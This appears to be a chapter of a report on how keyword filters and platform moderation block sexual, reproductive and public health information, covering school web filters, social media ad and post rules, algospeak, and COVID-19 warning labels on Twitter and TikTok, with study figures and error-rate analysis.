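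The researchers tested six filters common in schools and libraries: SmartFilter, 8e6, Websense, Cyber Patrol, Symantec Web Security and N2H2. A seventh, AOL Parental Controls, was made for homes and gave similar results. They ran the six at three settings. The least restrictive blocked only pornography. The intermediate one copied the settings of a real statewide school network and also blocked subjects such as nudity, drugs and hate material. The most restrictive added everything a school or library might plausibly block, including tobacco, swimsuits and dating. Richardson and Resnick describe the settings in more detail in *See No Evil*, the foundation's report on the study.

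| Setting | All health sites blocked | Health sites blocked in searches such as "safe sex", "condom" and "gay" | Pornography blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 1.4% | about 10% | 87% |
| Intermediate | 5% | 20–25% | 90% |
| Most restrictive | 24% | 50–60% | 91% |

The strictest setting blocked about 20 more of the 516 pornographic sites than the least restrictive one, but it also blocked nearly 700 more health sites. The change from the intermediate setting to the strictest accounted for about five of those additional pornographic sites and about 580 of the additional health sites.

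The last step achieved so little because most of the subjects it added had nothing to do with pornography. Even at the least restrictive setting, some filters blocked a sex education site run by Columbia University and a government site on sexually transmitted diseases. The intermediate setting also blocked a directory of suicide hotlines, and the strictest also blocked a paediatricians' guide to breastfeeding and federal resources on diabetes. It is odd for any school filter to block a page on diabetes, but a school that blocks tobacco as a subject can expect to lose pages on quitting smoking.

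The 1.4 per cent error rate is for the filters' least restrictive setting. California Healthline's *Internet Filters Often Block Sexual Health Information, Study Finds* reports that only one in 20 of the school districts and library systems surveyed for the study used that setting, so the second and third rows of the table are a better guide to what most students encountered at the time.

The researchers also counted the sites that at least one filter blocked. At the strictest setting, these were 63 per cent of all health sites and 91 per cent of the health sites found by searching for "safe sex". Some commentators presented these figures as though a single ordinary filter blocked that many sites. A student usually faces only one filter, so the averages in the table describe her situation better. The higher figures matter more to a health charity that wants to reach students everywhere. Woznicki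 (2002) reported in *Internet Filters Screen Out Health Information* that such organizations usually don't know that filters are blocking them.

### The case for filtering

The filtering industry welcomed the Kaiser study. David Burt, a spokesman for the filter manufacturer N2H2, said it had "laid to rest" the argument that pornography filters also block health information, according to KFF Health News' *Internet Filters Often Block Sex Education Sites, Study Says*. Victoria Rideout, a vice president of the foundation who co-wrote the study, partly agreed. "The message is, a little filtering is probably OK," she said in a story carried by Government Technology. The researchers thought that on the least restrictive setting, poor spelling and weak search skills would hinder a teenager more than the filter would.

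The filters in the study blocked 87 per cent of the pornography, which was a real benefit. But the study also found that teenagers looking for health information seldom came across pornography by accident, so the filters did little to protect those searches.

Defenders of filtering could also cite low error rates. Burt (2000), in *Supplemental Testimony of David Burt*, told a federal commission that SmartFilter had wrongly blocked 0.036 per cent of the pages people requested, and Cyber Patrol 0.073 per cent. EFF (2003), a digital rights group, tested nearly a million pages and examined a sample of 34 that N2H2 had classed as pornographic or sexual. It judged that N2H2 had misclassified 29 of them, or 85 per cent.

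The figures differ so much partly because Burt divided the errors by all the pages people requested, while EFF divided them by the pages a filter had put in its sexual categories. Neither figure is an error rate for a single subject such as HIV.

Even people using the same measure can get different error rates, depending on what they count. Cory Finnell, an expert for the government in the CIPA case, examined the sites that Cyber Patrol had blocked in the public libraries of Tacoma, Washington, and found that 53 of 836, about 6 per cent, had been blocked by mistake. He counted each site once, however many of its pages people had tried to open. When Nunberg counted page requests instead, the error rate rose above 50 per cent.

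Resnick, who served as an expert for the Washington library district, made a better argument for the defence. He objected to tests that pick websites at random, because library patrons mostly visit popular sites and manufacturers take more care to classify those correctly. He reported that his own study for the case supported both points. The argument is strong for everyday browsing but weaker for research, which often depends on a small clinic's website or a report that few people read.

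The Justice Department commissioned a test whose results also favoured filters. Three of five products blocked more than 90 per cent of 197 pornographic sites, and none blocked more than 9 per cent of 99 acceptable sites chosen to be confusing. Edelman suspected the testers had picked pornography that was easy to catch. He searched for one of their phrases, "free adult sex", and found that four filters blocked 86 per cent of the first 100 results but 79 per cent of results 701 to 795.

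A European Commission project in 2001 produced much worse results for filters. Its researchers tested ten filters on 4,449 sites in five languages. On average, the filters blocked 52 per cent of the pornography and 9 per cent of the harmless sites. They blocked 22 per cent of harmless sites on gay and lesbian issues and 19 per cent of those on sex education. However, the researchers used each product's strictest profile, which in many cases was designed to block those subjects.

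More recent advocates of protecting children online concede many of these failings. *Parents' Survey* (Tutor, 2025), a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, cites growing evidence that pornography harms children. But it also reports that filters often miss obscene material, that children can disable them, and that they can block too much information on medical treatment, drugs, alcohol and relationships.

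### A directory turned into a blocklist

The Kaiser study describes filtering software and the web as they were in 2002. Much of the later evidence comes from lawsuits and public records, which show more about what schools chose to block than about the filters' error rates.

In *PFLAG v. Camdenton R-III School District* (2012), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri examined a filter called URL Blacklist. The filter's anonymous creator, "Dr. Guardian", had drawn on DMOZ, a directory in which volunteers listed the best informational websites on each subject. DMOZ kept "sexuality" separate from "gay, lesbian, and bisexual", a section that covered subjects such as history, law and religion. URL Blacklist put more than 99 per cent of the sites from both sections into its "sexuality" category, and so blocked sites that the volunteers had chosen for their quality.

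The organizations suing the district identified 41 blocked sites supporting lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender (LGBT) people. Five other filters designed for schools blocked none of the 41. The district's filter, URL Blacklist, generally filed sites hostile to LGBT people under "religion", which the district did not block. When a religious site was supportive, as Evangelicals Concerned was, the filter put it under "sexuality".

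URL Blacklist was also bad at blocking pornography. In a test on 500 sexually explicit sites, it missed about 30 per cent, while a rival product, CIPAFilter, missed 3.2 per cent. CIPAFilter's own developer ran the test, so the results warrant some caution. But the judge had other evidence that the district was not simply trying to comply with CIPA. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had written to officials twice about the blocks, and they unblocked only the four sites named in its letters. A school board member had also expressed concern about students reading "websites saying it's okay to be gay".

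The district argued that students could ask for any site to be unblocked, and it had granted about 80 per cent of some 2,000 requests. It had therefore admitted error in most of the blocks that students challenged. One student told the court she was afraid that a request would draw attention to her and lead to more taunting. The request form asked for a username based on the student's name, giving the example "jdoe for John Doe".

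The judge found that the district was likely violating the First Amendment. She gave it 30 days to stop using the filter as configured and said any replacement must not discriminate against sites that support LGBT people, according to the Student Press Law Center's *Court orders Mo. district to stop blocking pro-LGBT websites* (2012).

The lawsuit was part of a wider campaign. The ACLU's *Don't Filter Me* (2012) argued that the filters it challenged were designed to target LGBT sites with no sexually explicit content. Two manufacturers, Lightspeed and iboss, removed such filter categories in response. Others kept them, and the ruling bound only one district.

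### What school records show

More than a decade after the Camdenton case, The Markup asked Rockwood School District, also in Missouri and about 150 miles from Camdenton, about its filter. The district's chief information officer said he had never heard of the case. The filter, ContentKeeper, had blocked almost 50 sites for LGBT readers under the category "human sexuality". None of them showed pornographic images. Middle school students could not open the site of The Trevor Project, which works to prevent suicide among LGBT young people, but could open the site of Focus on the Family, a Christian group that opposes homosexuality.

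The Markup's *How We Investigated Web Censorship in Schools* (2024) reports that journalists asked 26 school districts for lists of the sites their filters had blocked in the previous 30 days, and 16 provided records. The journalists had started with the 15 districts that had banned the most books, so the sample does not represent American schools in general. Together, the 16 districts recorded more than 1.9 billion blocks in a month, including advertisements and other parts of pages that students would not necessarily have noticed.

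Little of the blocked content was pornography. In the 13 districts that reported categories, neither "porn" nor "nudity" ranked among the ten most-blocked, and they reached the top 20 only in Palm Beach County and Seattle. Games, social media and advertisements ranked much higher. Most of the blocking therefore had some purpose other than the one stated in the law. The low count does not show that blocking pornography is useless, because students who know about a filter may not try to get past it.

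Eight of the districts blocked sites labelled "sex education" or "abortion", and nine blocked sites under a "health" label. Some of these blocks affected only guests on the network. A visiting debate team, for example, might not be able to open the website of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, even though the districts' students could. Other blocks affected the districts' own students. In Fort Worth, Texas, Maya Perez tried to prepare a presentation on abortion access and health care disparities for her school's feminist club. "Page after page was just blocked, blocked, blocked," she said. She read the pages on her phone and typed her notes into the school computer, which a student without a phone or a data plan could not have done.

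School districts have discretion over what their filters block. Seattle's filter, Securly, has a "sexual content" category made up of sexual health and LGBT advocacy sites, and the district does not block it. Securly's spokesman defended the category, saying it lets schools allow such sites for suitable age groups. Schools in Forsyth County, Georgia, have banned books, but the county's filter has no category for LGBT resources, though it did block several videos about Picasso.

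Some school filters stay active on laptops that students take home, so a student with no other computer has filtered access in the evening too. WIRED's *Inside America's School Internet Censorship Machine* describes students in Albuquerque whose questions about suicide risk were blocked on their take-home laptops. WIRED analysed more than 117 million blocking records from the district, covering January 2022 to August 2023, according to beSpacific's excerpt of the article.

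Administrators see less of a problem. Scott Hansen, the chief technology officer of schools in Manatee County, Florida, told The Markup that early filters "were all terrible" but that the leading ones now sort the web well and that few teachers ask him to unblock anything. His district's records also show teachers unable to open sex education sites. Surveys suggest that the small number of requests understates the problem. In a Center for Democracy and Technology survey, 57 per cent of teachers and nearly three-quarters of students said that filters made it harder to complete assignments. CalMatters (2025) later reported about 70 per cent for both groups. These figures cover all blocking, including blocks on video sites, and do not show how much of the frustration concerns health.

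### Home filters and age checks

Many parents choose not to use web filters at home. *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of Technological Interventions* cites research with parents in Australia, Britain and the United States, very few of whom had used internet filters. A common reason was that parents thought children could easily get around the filters.

Britain's large internet providers offer filters that cover a whole household. In 2014 the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organization, tested 100,000 popular websites on the country's home and mobile networks and found nearly a fifth of them blocked by at least one filter. That total includes pornography the filters were meant to stop. Like the Kaiser study's highest figures, it also combines blocks from several filters, while most households have only one.

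Since July 2025 Britain has also relied on age checks. The Online Safety Act requires websites that carry pornography to confirm that their users are adults, for example with a face scan or an identity document. Platforms that children use must also keep children away from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

Unlike a keyword filter, an age gate checks the reader's age, and an adult who passes can read everything behind it. But the platform still has to decide which pages to put there. If it relies on a word list or a broad label such as "adult", it can make the same mistakes as a filter, because people recovering from self-harm use many of the same words as people who encourage it. If a platform labels a forum for rape survivors "adult", a sixteen-year-old survivor cannot read it, and neither can an adult who will not show her face or passport.

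## Moderation and advertising rules on social platforms

A school's web filter affects only the people on its network, but when Instagram or TikTok restricts a post, it becomes harder for everyone to find. The clinic or charity that wrote the post can also lose its account. Health researchers depend on these platforms as well, to recruit volunteers through paid advertisements.

### From the written rule to the appeal

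Lauren Kahre, a health policy strategist, posted on Meta's Threads that abortion pills are "great to have around". She gave their shelf life and recommended Plan C, a group that explains how to obtain them. Meta removed the post under its rule on restricted goods, which prohibits attempts to buy, sell, trade, donate or ask for medicines. Pinsof and York (2026) describe the case in *Prescription Drugs in Pregnancy and Childbirth*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and submitted to the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews disputed decisions by Meta. EFF collected nearly 100 reports from clinics, educators, researchers and others, and concluded that almost none of the posts and accounts it reviewed had broken a stated rule.

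Kahre was not selling anything, so the rule as written did not cover her note, although Meta could argue that she was helping readers buy a prescription drug. Pinsof and York accept that moderation is difficult when a drug is legal in one place and illegal in another. But if Meta wants to ban directions to a supplier, it can write an explicit rule against them.

Platforms' written rules are often more permissive than their enforcement. Meta told Cosmopolitan (2025) that its policy lets advertisers promote sexual health, wellness and reproductive products. In October 2026, it told the BBC that it allows women's health content and is consulting health groups about improving its systems. Google said in 2025 that it had long accepted ads for various sexual health products and had recently widened the range, according to the news site Context. TikTok said that its guidelines apply to "everyone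 and everything".

The platforms treat abortion more strictly. MSI Reproductive Choices' *Meta and Google restrict access to reproductive health information* (2024) reports that both companies restricted advertising by local abortion providers in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Plan C says Google has barred it from advertising for years.

When an automated check or a moderator finds that a post breaks a rule, the platform can remove it, limit it to adults or suspend the account. It can reject an advertisement. It can also leave a post up but recommend it to fewer people, which users call *shadowbanning*. Thomas (2025) describes a sexual health educator, Kim Adamski, whose Instagram account did not appear among search suggestions, so people could find it only by typing her full username.

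Appeals work badly for small organizations. Many people who wrote to EFF had received no answer to their appeals, and some got their accounts back only after press attention or with help from someone who knew a Meta employee. The Red River Women's Clinic, which had posted about the abortion drug mifepristone, was one of these. Shadowbanning is even harder to challenge because users usually aren't notified. TikTok tells some creators that it has labelled their work "sensitive", which limits its reach, but they cannot appeal.

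Two laws are meant to improve how platforms moderate content. The European Union's Digital Services Act, fully in force since 2024, requires large platforms to be more open about moderation and to handle complaints effectively. In March 2025 campaigners filed complaints under the act on behalf of six women's health companies, but they had received no meaningful response by the end of June, according to Tech.eu's *Stop censoring our bodies* (2025). In Britain, the minister Kanishka Narayan said in December 2025 that large platforms would not be able to remove content arbitrarily once the remaining duties in the Online Safety Act took effect (Parallel Parliament, *Social Media*, 2025).

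A duty about removing posts may not help people whose posts stay up but go unseen. In a House of Commons debate in May 2026, recorded in Hansard as *Women's Health and Wellbeing* (2026), the opening MP warned colleagues to expect words that platforms consider too sexual, such as "vaginal atrophy" and "pelvic prolapse". Later, an MP told the minister that "it is difficult to appeal against shadow-banning".

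### Word lists, trained models and people

Platforms use word lists, classifiers for text and images, and human moderators, but they don't publish how much each contributes. A person whose post disappears usually can't tell which was responsible.

The clearest sign of word matching comes from a company that sells full-body pillows for pregnant women. Instagram removed one of its advertisements in January 2025, and the seller says Meta explained by phone that the word "pregnancy" was the problem. The company had to remove the word from its product names and web addresses, and Meta lifted the restriction after ten months of discussion. Kim (2026), in *'임신·자궁'이 민감한 단어?*, relays the story from the BBC.

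Amazon also seems to act on single words. Tess Cosad, whose company sells a home insemination kit, told Context that Amazon would not let her use "vagina" on a showcase page but accepted "semen". A model that classified the whole page would have little reason to treat the two words differently, but someone writing a list of banned words could easily include one and forget the other.

Ahmed, Meletti and Lau (2026) tested Amazon more systematically and found 17,842 products that its American store would not ship to at least one region of the world. Many of the restrictions followed from regulations on goods such as car seats, but books were the most common category, and many of the restricted books dealt with LGBT life, health or religion. Index on Censorship lists rainbow-coloured hair extensions and Friedrich Nietzsche's *The Gay Science*, an 1882 work of philosophy, among the restricted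 products. The most likely explanation is a keyword match on "rainbow" and "gay", since a person checking either product would have seen that it was not a book about homosexuality.

Other cases seem to involve trained models rather than keyword lists. In 2023 the Oversight Board took up abortion posts that a "hostile speech classifier" had flagged, and Meta then agreed that they broke no rule. CDT and ACLU (2023), two civil liberties groups, argued that Meta had trained the classifier too broadly. The British charity Breast Cancer Now complains in its November 2026 campaign, *Add your name*, that Meta restricts or deletes even simple illustrations of the signs of breast cancer. Meta treats educational nudity as sensitive, so the picture is a more likely cause than the caption. According to Kim, Meta also removed a video about a woman with endometriosis as "political content", a label that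 a list of sexual words could not explain.

User reports also cause some removals. Fatma Ibrahim, who runs The Sex Talk Arabic, told Context that critics report her work to moderators and that these reports can lead to suspensions.

Sellers have trouble finding out the rules in advance. On Amazon's forum, a seller of sexual wellness products posting as Seller_ww4JmQV9RVD1x asked whether there was a list of restricted words. An employee replied that Amazon generally doesn't provide one and pointed to its guidelines on adult products. Not all these blocks should be attributed to keyword filters, but the ones involving "pregnancy" and "vagina" are hard to explain any other way.

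### The Center for Intimacy Justice survey

In February 2025 the Center for Intimacy Justice, an American advocacy group, published *The Digital Gag*, a report on sexual and reproductive health content on Meta, Google, TikTok and Amazon. It surveyed 159 nonprofits, companies and content creators who together serve people in more than 180 countries. More than half said that platforms had rejected, hidden or age-restricted their advertisements, according to Lachner, in *Digital censorship of intimate health*. Femtech Insider gives the main results by platform:

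| Platform | Advertisements | Posts, listings and accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 84% of businesses and 76% of nonprofits had some rejected | 63% had posts removed |
| Google | 66% had some rejected; 58% faced age limits or other restrictions | – |
| TikTok | 48% had some rejected | 55% had posts removed |
| Amazon | – | 64% had listings removed; 34% had accounts suspended |

The CIJ report argues that platforms are more lenient towards men's products. Feminism in India's *CIJ Report Shows How Tech Giants Systematically Remove Content About Women's Health* reproduces one of its comparisons: Meta accepted an advertisement from the company hims for an erection drug with the slogan "Get hard or your money back", but rejected one from wisp that offered prescription treatment for urinary tract infections and warned that some spread to the kidneys. It is hard to see how a rule against suggestive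 advertising, if applied to both, would lead Meta to reject only the wisp advertisement.

Meta may not have applied the same rule to both advertisements. The wisp advertisement promised prescription treatment "without insurance or appointments", so a check on the sale of medicines could have stopped it. But the hims advertisement also sold a prescription drug and should have gone through the same check. One pair of advertisements from two companies is not enough to settle the question, because the companies may have had different records with Meta or different reviewers.

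When Context asked the platforms about the report, Google and TikTok pointed to their appeals procedures. Amazon said that sellers who suspected a misclassification should contact its support team. Meta did not respond. None of the four companies gave its own rejection rate.

The survey does not provide one either. The respondents chose to take part, and an organization that has lost its account has more reason to answer than one that has had no trouble. The percentages also count organizations, so a company with one rejected advertisement counts the same as a company with hundreds. Suppose that Meta rejected only 2 per cent of these advertisements, at random. By the formula used earlier for long documents, a company that submitted 90 would have an 84 per cent chance of at least one rejection:

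1 − 0.98^90 = 0.84

The 84 per cent figure for Meta could therefore reflect a very low error rate or a very high one. The survey also relies on what respondents can see. On TikTok, 52 per cent of creators believed that the platform had shadowbanned them, but creators can't easily tell a shadowban from a post that interests few people. Some of the rejections may have been correct under the rules, and the figures for lost revenue, up to $5 million a year for a single organization on Meta, are respondents' own estimates. Frida, which sells maternal health products, supported the research and has an interest in looser advertising rules.

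The survey does establish that the problem affects many organizations on all four platforms, often without explanation. Among the groups whose advertisements Meta rejected, 31 per cent said they had not been told why. The British campaign group CensHERship found much the same when it surveyed nearly 200 people who work in women's health, 96 per cent of whom had experienced some restriction. Frequency is more informative, and Hybrid's *Why the Government needs to address censorship of women’s health* reports that 38 per cent of respondents to one CensHERship survey had experienced ten or more incidents in a year.

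### The search for a matched test

A better test of unequal treatment would submit many pairs of advertisements from similar accounts, with each pair differing only in whether the advertisements addressed women or men. An experiment by Essity, which makes Bodyform sanitary products, comes closest to this, but it used ordinary posts instead of advertisements and involved only two people.

When the influencer Aly Boghici posted about menopause, pain during sex and vaginal dryness, her posts reached 66 per cent fewer non-followers than usual and received 69 per cent fewer comments, according to Mumsnet's *Medical misogyny doesn’t stop at the GP’s door*, a guest post by Essity. When her husband posted similar material on men's health, his engagement rose by 76 per cent, according to Ground News' *Women's Health Content Is 3 Times More Likely to Be Censored*.

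The fall in reach among non-followers is consistent with shadowbanning, since a platform has to recommend a post for them to see it. It is also consistent with an audience that came for family life and scrolled past posts about vaginal dryness, because platforms recommend a post less when its first readers ignore it. The husband and wife have different followers and usually post about different things, so comparing them cannot separate the two explanations. Essity could have separated them better by having each spouse post about both women's and men's health.

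The Center for Intimacy Justice also compared search suggestions on Amazon, which anyone can check. The search box offered many suggestions for "erectile dysfunction" and few or none for "vaginal health". Because both searches use the same system, the comparison avoids the problem of different advertisers. But shoppers' habits may affect the suggestions, so the difference doesn't prove that Amazon suppressed anything.

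### Recruiting volunteers for health studies

Studies of HIV among young gay, bisexual and transgender people need volunteers who may not have told anyone about their sexuality. Social media advertising can reach them privately, even in places with no clinic or community centre. *Limited Interaction Targeted Epidemiology of HIV*, a report on an American study called Keeping it LITE, describes three ways platform rules hindered the study.

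Before recruitment began, Facebook and Instagram stopped letting advertisers select people by sexual orientation. The researchers had to select them by interests instead, such as films and brands that their youth advisers thought were popular with the people they wanted to reach. Snapchat stopped showing minors advertisements for clinical trials or other research on any subject, stigmatized or not, so the study could use it only to recruit adults.

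Facebook and Instagram also flagged some of the study's advertisements as inappropriate for minors. Most of these showed young people holding hands, hugging or looking at each other fondly. The researchers could not use the pictures in paid advertising, only in ordinary posts, which mainly reach people who already follow a study.

An image classifier or a human reviewer is more likely to have flagged the ads than a word list. The researchers noticed that beach scenes, swimwear and shorts were most likely to be flagged, so bare skin may have mattered more than whether the couples were the same sex. They could have tested this by submitting the same poses with heterosexual couples, but that would have used advertising money meant for recruiting teenagers.

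Earlier researchers had an easier time recruiting. *How Best to Obtain Valid, Verifiable Data Online From Male Couples?* describes 13 Facebook campaigns that recruited for an HIV prevention programme in 2015 and 2016. Each campaign lasted 72 hours and, on average, reached about 110,000 people and brought about 3,500 clicks, or roughly 3 per cent. The team could select men who were "interested in men", an option that Keeping it LITE no longer had. Its advertisements were also cautiously worded. A typical one invited male couples to try "a cool, new online health & relationship program" and did not mention HIV or sex.

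Cautious wording helps an advertisement pass a keyword filter, but volunteers then learn what the study is about only after they click. Some will leave at that point, and the researchers have already paid to reach them.

Meta locked the Instagram account of RISE, a reproductive health research centre at Emory University in Atlanta, because the centre had posted about the abortion drug mifepristone. Pinsof and York report that Meta eventually restored the account, but the lock had already done considerable damage to the centre's outreach.

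### Which words advertisers may use

In 2021 The Markup found that Google used a blocklist to control how advertisers chose YouTube videos. Advertisers could type a phrase into Google Ads to get a list of related videos and channels to advertise on, but Google returned no results for some phrases.

An empty result could mean that Google had blocked the phrase or that YouTube had no relevant videos. To tell which, journalists at The Markup compared the code returned for nonsense strings with the code for profanity and other terms they knew Google blocked. The codes differed, and many phrases about racial justice produced the same code as profanity, according to *Google Blocks Advertisers from Targeting Black Lives Matter YouTube Videos* (2021).

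The journalists tested 62 phrases on social and racial justice. Four advocacy groups had suggested the phrases, and Harvard researchers helped narrow them down to the least ambiguous. Google blocked about a third, including "Black Lives Matter" and "Black power". It allowed "White lives matter" and "White power", and offered more than 100 million videos and channels for the latter. It also blocked "Muslim fashion" but allowed "Christian fashion".

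When The Markup shared its findings, Google blocked the white supremacist phrases too. It also blocked more of the racial justice phrases, including "Black excellence" and "antiracism", raising the number blocked from about 20 to at least 50 of the 62. Google now treated the two sets of phrases more equally, but advertisers who wanted to support videos about racism had fewer ways to find them.

Google also changed the code, so that newly blocked phrases looked exactly like nonsense strings. The Markup's *How We Discovered Google’s Hate Blocklist for Ad Placements on YouTube* (2021) points out that this made it much harder to repeat the test with other words. A researcher today could not use this method to check whether Google blocks "HIV" or "endometriosis".

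Google has a respectable reason for restricting such phrases. Its policy bars advertisers from targeting people by identity or belief, partly because they could use this "to stigmatize an individual". An advertiser who can find videos for gay teenagers can also advertise conversion therapy to them. But this policy doesn't explain why Google allowed "Christian fashion" but not "Muslim fashion". Google's spokesman declined to say whether anyone had used the listed phrases for discriminatory targeting.

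The test also didn't show that the videos lost their advertisements. In its reply, *In the news*, YouTube said that videos about Black Lives Matter and Black culture "can and do monetize". Both accounts can be true, because an advertiser can reach a video without searching for it by that phrase. Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company, told The Markup that the block made it harder to reach people interested in the movement, but nobody outside Google knows how much money the creators lost. Advertisers could also easily get round the block by searching for "BlackLivesMatter" without spaces. The first channel Google suggested for that term belonged to Steven Crowder, a right-wing commentator who had posted a video mocking Black farmers.

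Advertisers also keep their own blocklists. After some companies boycotted YouTube in 2017 because their advertisements had run beside hate videos, an industry known as *brand safety* developed to list words for advertisers to avoid. The Markup reports that news outlets complained of advertisements disappearing from some of their articles, including ones about "Black people". A list containing "lesbian" or "HIV" would likewise remove advertisements from a report on lesbian couples or a new HIV treatment. Readers could still open the article, but the newspaper would earn less from it and have less reason to commission another.

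Nandini Jammi, a consultant who criticizes the industry, says that publishers cannot challenge these decisions because they cannot see the lists. Advertisers are free to choose where they spend their money, and a hotel chain may reasonably not want its advertisement beside a report of a massacre, but a word list also removes advertisements from reports that would embarrass nobody.

### What altered spellings cost

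Many people who write about sexual health now disguise their words, a habit called *algospeak*. They write "seggs" for "sex" and "loob" for "lube", add asterisks, use emojis, or choose vaguer phrases such as "doing it" for "intercourse". A spokeswoman for Lovehoney, which sells sex toys, told Lachner that the company even censors "period" and "cycle" to stop platforms deleting its posts. Nobody outside the platforms can tell which of these precautions are necessary, so writers copy one another and probably avoid many words that no filter would have stopped.

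Altered spellings make information harder to find. A woman who searches for "lube" because sex hurts after menopause may not find a post about "loob". Misspelled hashtags have the same problem, and platforms can also block the correct term, which a newly diagnosed patient would naturally search for. According to Kim, Athena Lamnisos, who heads the gynaecological cancer charity The Eve Appeal, says that #vaginalcancer does not appear on Instagram at all.

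Vaguer words also make advice less accurate. The risk of catching HIV differs greatly between oral, vaginal and anal sex, so advice about "doing it" omits a distinction readers need. Cosad considered replacing "vagina" with "birth canal" for her insemination kit, which would have made it less clear to customers where to use it, but she left Amazon instead.

Google pushes advertisers towards clinical language. It recommends "vaginismus" over "sex pain" or "pain during sex", although people search for "sex pain" five times as often, according to Feminism in India. Vaginismus, an involuntary tightening of the vaginal muscles, is only one cause of pain during sex, so a woman whose pain comes from endometriosis could look up the word and conclude that the advertisement was not for her.

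Some organizations refuse to change their wording. Neighborhood Feminists, a Dutch charity that supplies menstrual products to people who cannot afford them, believes that it gets less attention on Instagram because it describes menstruation plainly, but says that euphemisms would reinforce the shame it is trying to reduce. Disguised words also hinder researchers who study what people say online about sex and illness. These researchers usually collect posts by searching for keywords, so they miss posts that say "seggs" instead of "sex" unless they know to search for that spelling.

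## Health misinformation rules applied by keyword

When COVID-19 spread in early 2020, the large platforms began to label or remove false claims about it. A keyword match can find posts about vaccines but cannot separate the false ones from the true ones, so a platform that enforces a misinformation rule by keyword filters the whole subject.

### Three sentences about one vaccine

The MMR vaccine protects against measles, mumps and rubella, and large studies have found no link between it and autism. Three invented posts might read:

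> The MMR vaccine causes autism.
>
> The MMR vaccine does not cause autism.
>
> Autism was equally common in children who had the MMR vaccine and in those who had not.

The first is a false claim, the second corrects it and the third reports a research finding. A filter that looks for "vaccine" and "autism" blocks all three. If the operator lists the phrase "causes autism" instead, the correction and the finding get through. But the filter also blocks a paediatrician's message that "there is no evidence that the vaccine causes autism", and misses a parent's message that "he stopped talking a week after his jab".

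To separate the three posts, someone has to work out what each writer claims and then compare it with the evidence. Filtering pornography involves no such comparison. Even a careful reader can get it wrong, because some alarming claims are true. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, for example, occasionally cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mostly in young men. In October 2021 Meta said it would remove posts implying that the COVID-19 vaccine was unsafe, untested or ineffective for children, according to techyes (2021). A cardiologist's report on myocarditis in teenage boys would use most of the same words as the posts Meta said it would remove.

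Real posts overlap in the same way. *The Role of the Crowd in Countering Misinformation* (2020) gives examples of tweets about the theory that 5G, a mobile phone technology, was behind the pandemic. One writer called the virus a way for corporations to install 5G unobserved, another linked to a fact-check of the theory, and a third asked how anyone could believe it, but all three mentioned both 5G and the coronavirus.

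*People Still Care About Facts* (2020) describes a larger set of tweets, from early 2020, that contained both a COVID-19 keyword and "5G". About 19,000 promoted a 5G conspiracy theory, 38,700 promoted other conspiracy theories about the virus and 157,000 promoted none. If a filter had blocked every tweet in the set, about 9 per cent of the blocked tweets would have promoted the 5G theory, and 27 per cent would have promoted a conspiracy theory of any kind. These percentages are approximate because software labelled the tweets and the sample was not random.

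### "Oxygen" and "frequency"

Twitter had been labelling tweets that blamed 5G for the pandemic, a belief that had led people in Britain to burn down phone masts. On the morning of 26 June 2020, users noticed that its keyword matching had also put the label "Get the facts about COVID-19" on jokes and on remarks about scuba diving.

Reports differ on which words triggered Twitter's label. Vice named "5G" and "oxygen", while Gizmodo (2020) added "frequency" and reproduced a tweet suggesting that "oxygen" and "frequency" were enough. *I Won the Election!* (Zannettou, 2021) later documented two wrongly labelled tweets that both contained "oxygen" and either "frequency" or "frequently". Twitter probably targeted these words because of a theory that 5G uses a frequency that sucks oxygen out of the air, but it had not confirmed this. "Oxygen" and "frequency" are also routine words in respiratory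 medicine. During a respiratory pandemic, a doctor describing the frequency of low oxygen levels among pneumonia patients would have used both.

Twitter said it preferred to label too much to reduce harm, and apologized the next day for labels on unrelated tweets. The labelling had largely stopped by noon on the Friday, though Business Insider found existing labels still in place on Monday. Vice observed that tweets resembling real conspiracy theories were by then going unlabelled, so Twitter had reduced its wrongful labels partly by missing more of the tweets it meant to label.

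Nobody outside Twitter could say how often the COVID-19 label was wrong. Zannettou collected 79 million tweets that verified users posted in 2020 and found 2,244 with a warning label attached directly. Most of these came from the weeks around the American election, so only 26 had the COVID-19 label, too few to estimate an error rate.

### Warning labels on TikTok

*Learn the Facts About COVID-19* (Ling, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2022) collected 41,583 TikTok videos in May 2021 by searching for 26 pandemic-related hashtags. TikTok had put a warning label on 46 per cent of them, nearly always "Learn the facts about COVID-19" or "Learn more about COVID-19 vaccines".

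The hashtag largely determined whether a video got a label. TikTok had labelled 99 per cent of videos tagged #coronavirus and 98 per cent of those tagged #covidvaccine, but only 23 per cent of those tagged #mrna and 10 per cent of those tagged #mask. People often add popular hashtags to unrelated videos to attract viewers. A random sample included 143 English-language videos unrelated to COVID-19, and 33 of them had a COVID-19 label.

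The researchers then watched the 222 videos in the sample that did concern COVID-19 and judged which ones deserved a warning, either because they contained false claims or because they encouraged harmful behaviour. Their counts give this table:

| | Labelled | Not labelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or harmful | 20 | 17 | 37 |
| Harmless | 83 | 102 | 185 |
| Total | 103 | 119 | 222 |

TikTok labelled 54 per cent of the false or harmful videos (the labels' recall) and 45 per cent of the harmless ones. With just 37 false or harmful videos, that gap of nine percentage points could easily be due to chance. Ling and colleagues report wrongful labels as 37 per cent of all 222 videos, but they made up 81 per cent of the labelled videos, giving the labels a precision of 19 per cent.

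In one of the harmless videos, the World Health Organization (WHO) warned young people that they too could end up in hospital. In one of the unlabelled videos, two women in face masks prepared a burnt orange with brown sugar as a cure for COVID-19. A filter that looked for opposition to masks would also have missed that video.

A label that appears on both the WHO's advice and a fake remedy doesn't help a viewer tell them apart. TikTok could object that neither label accuses anyone of lying. If the company meant the labels to direct viewers to reliable information, it was right to put them on every video about the pandemic, and the WHO had no cause for complaint. The figures above depend on the researchers' assumption that only false or harmful videos should have labels. They also depend on the researchers' judgement of which videos deserved a warning, and two of the researchers agreed less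 often about that than about anything else they coded.

### Whether labels and removals work

The design of a label affects whether people believe the post. *Misinformation Warning Labels* (Sharevski, Jachim and colleagues, 2021) compared two forms of label that Twitter used on false claims about COVID-19 vaccines. A cover that hid the tweet until the reader clicked through made people rate the claim as less accurate, but a tag below the tweet did not. Twitter's "Get the facts" label was a tag, which was less effective but easier to attach widely.

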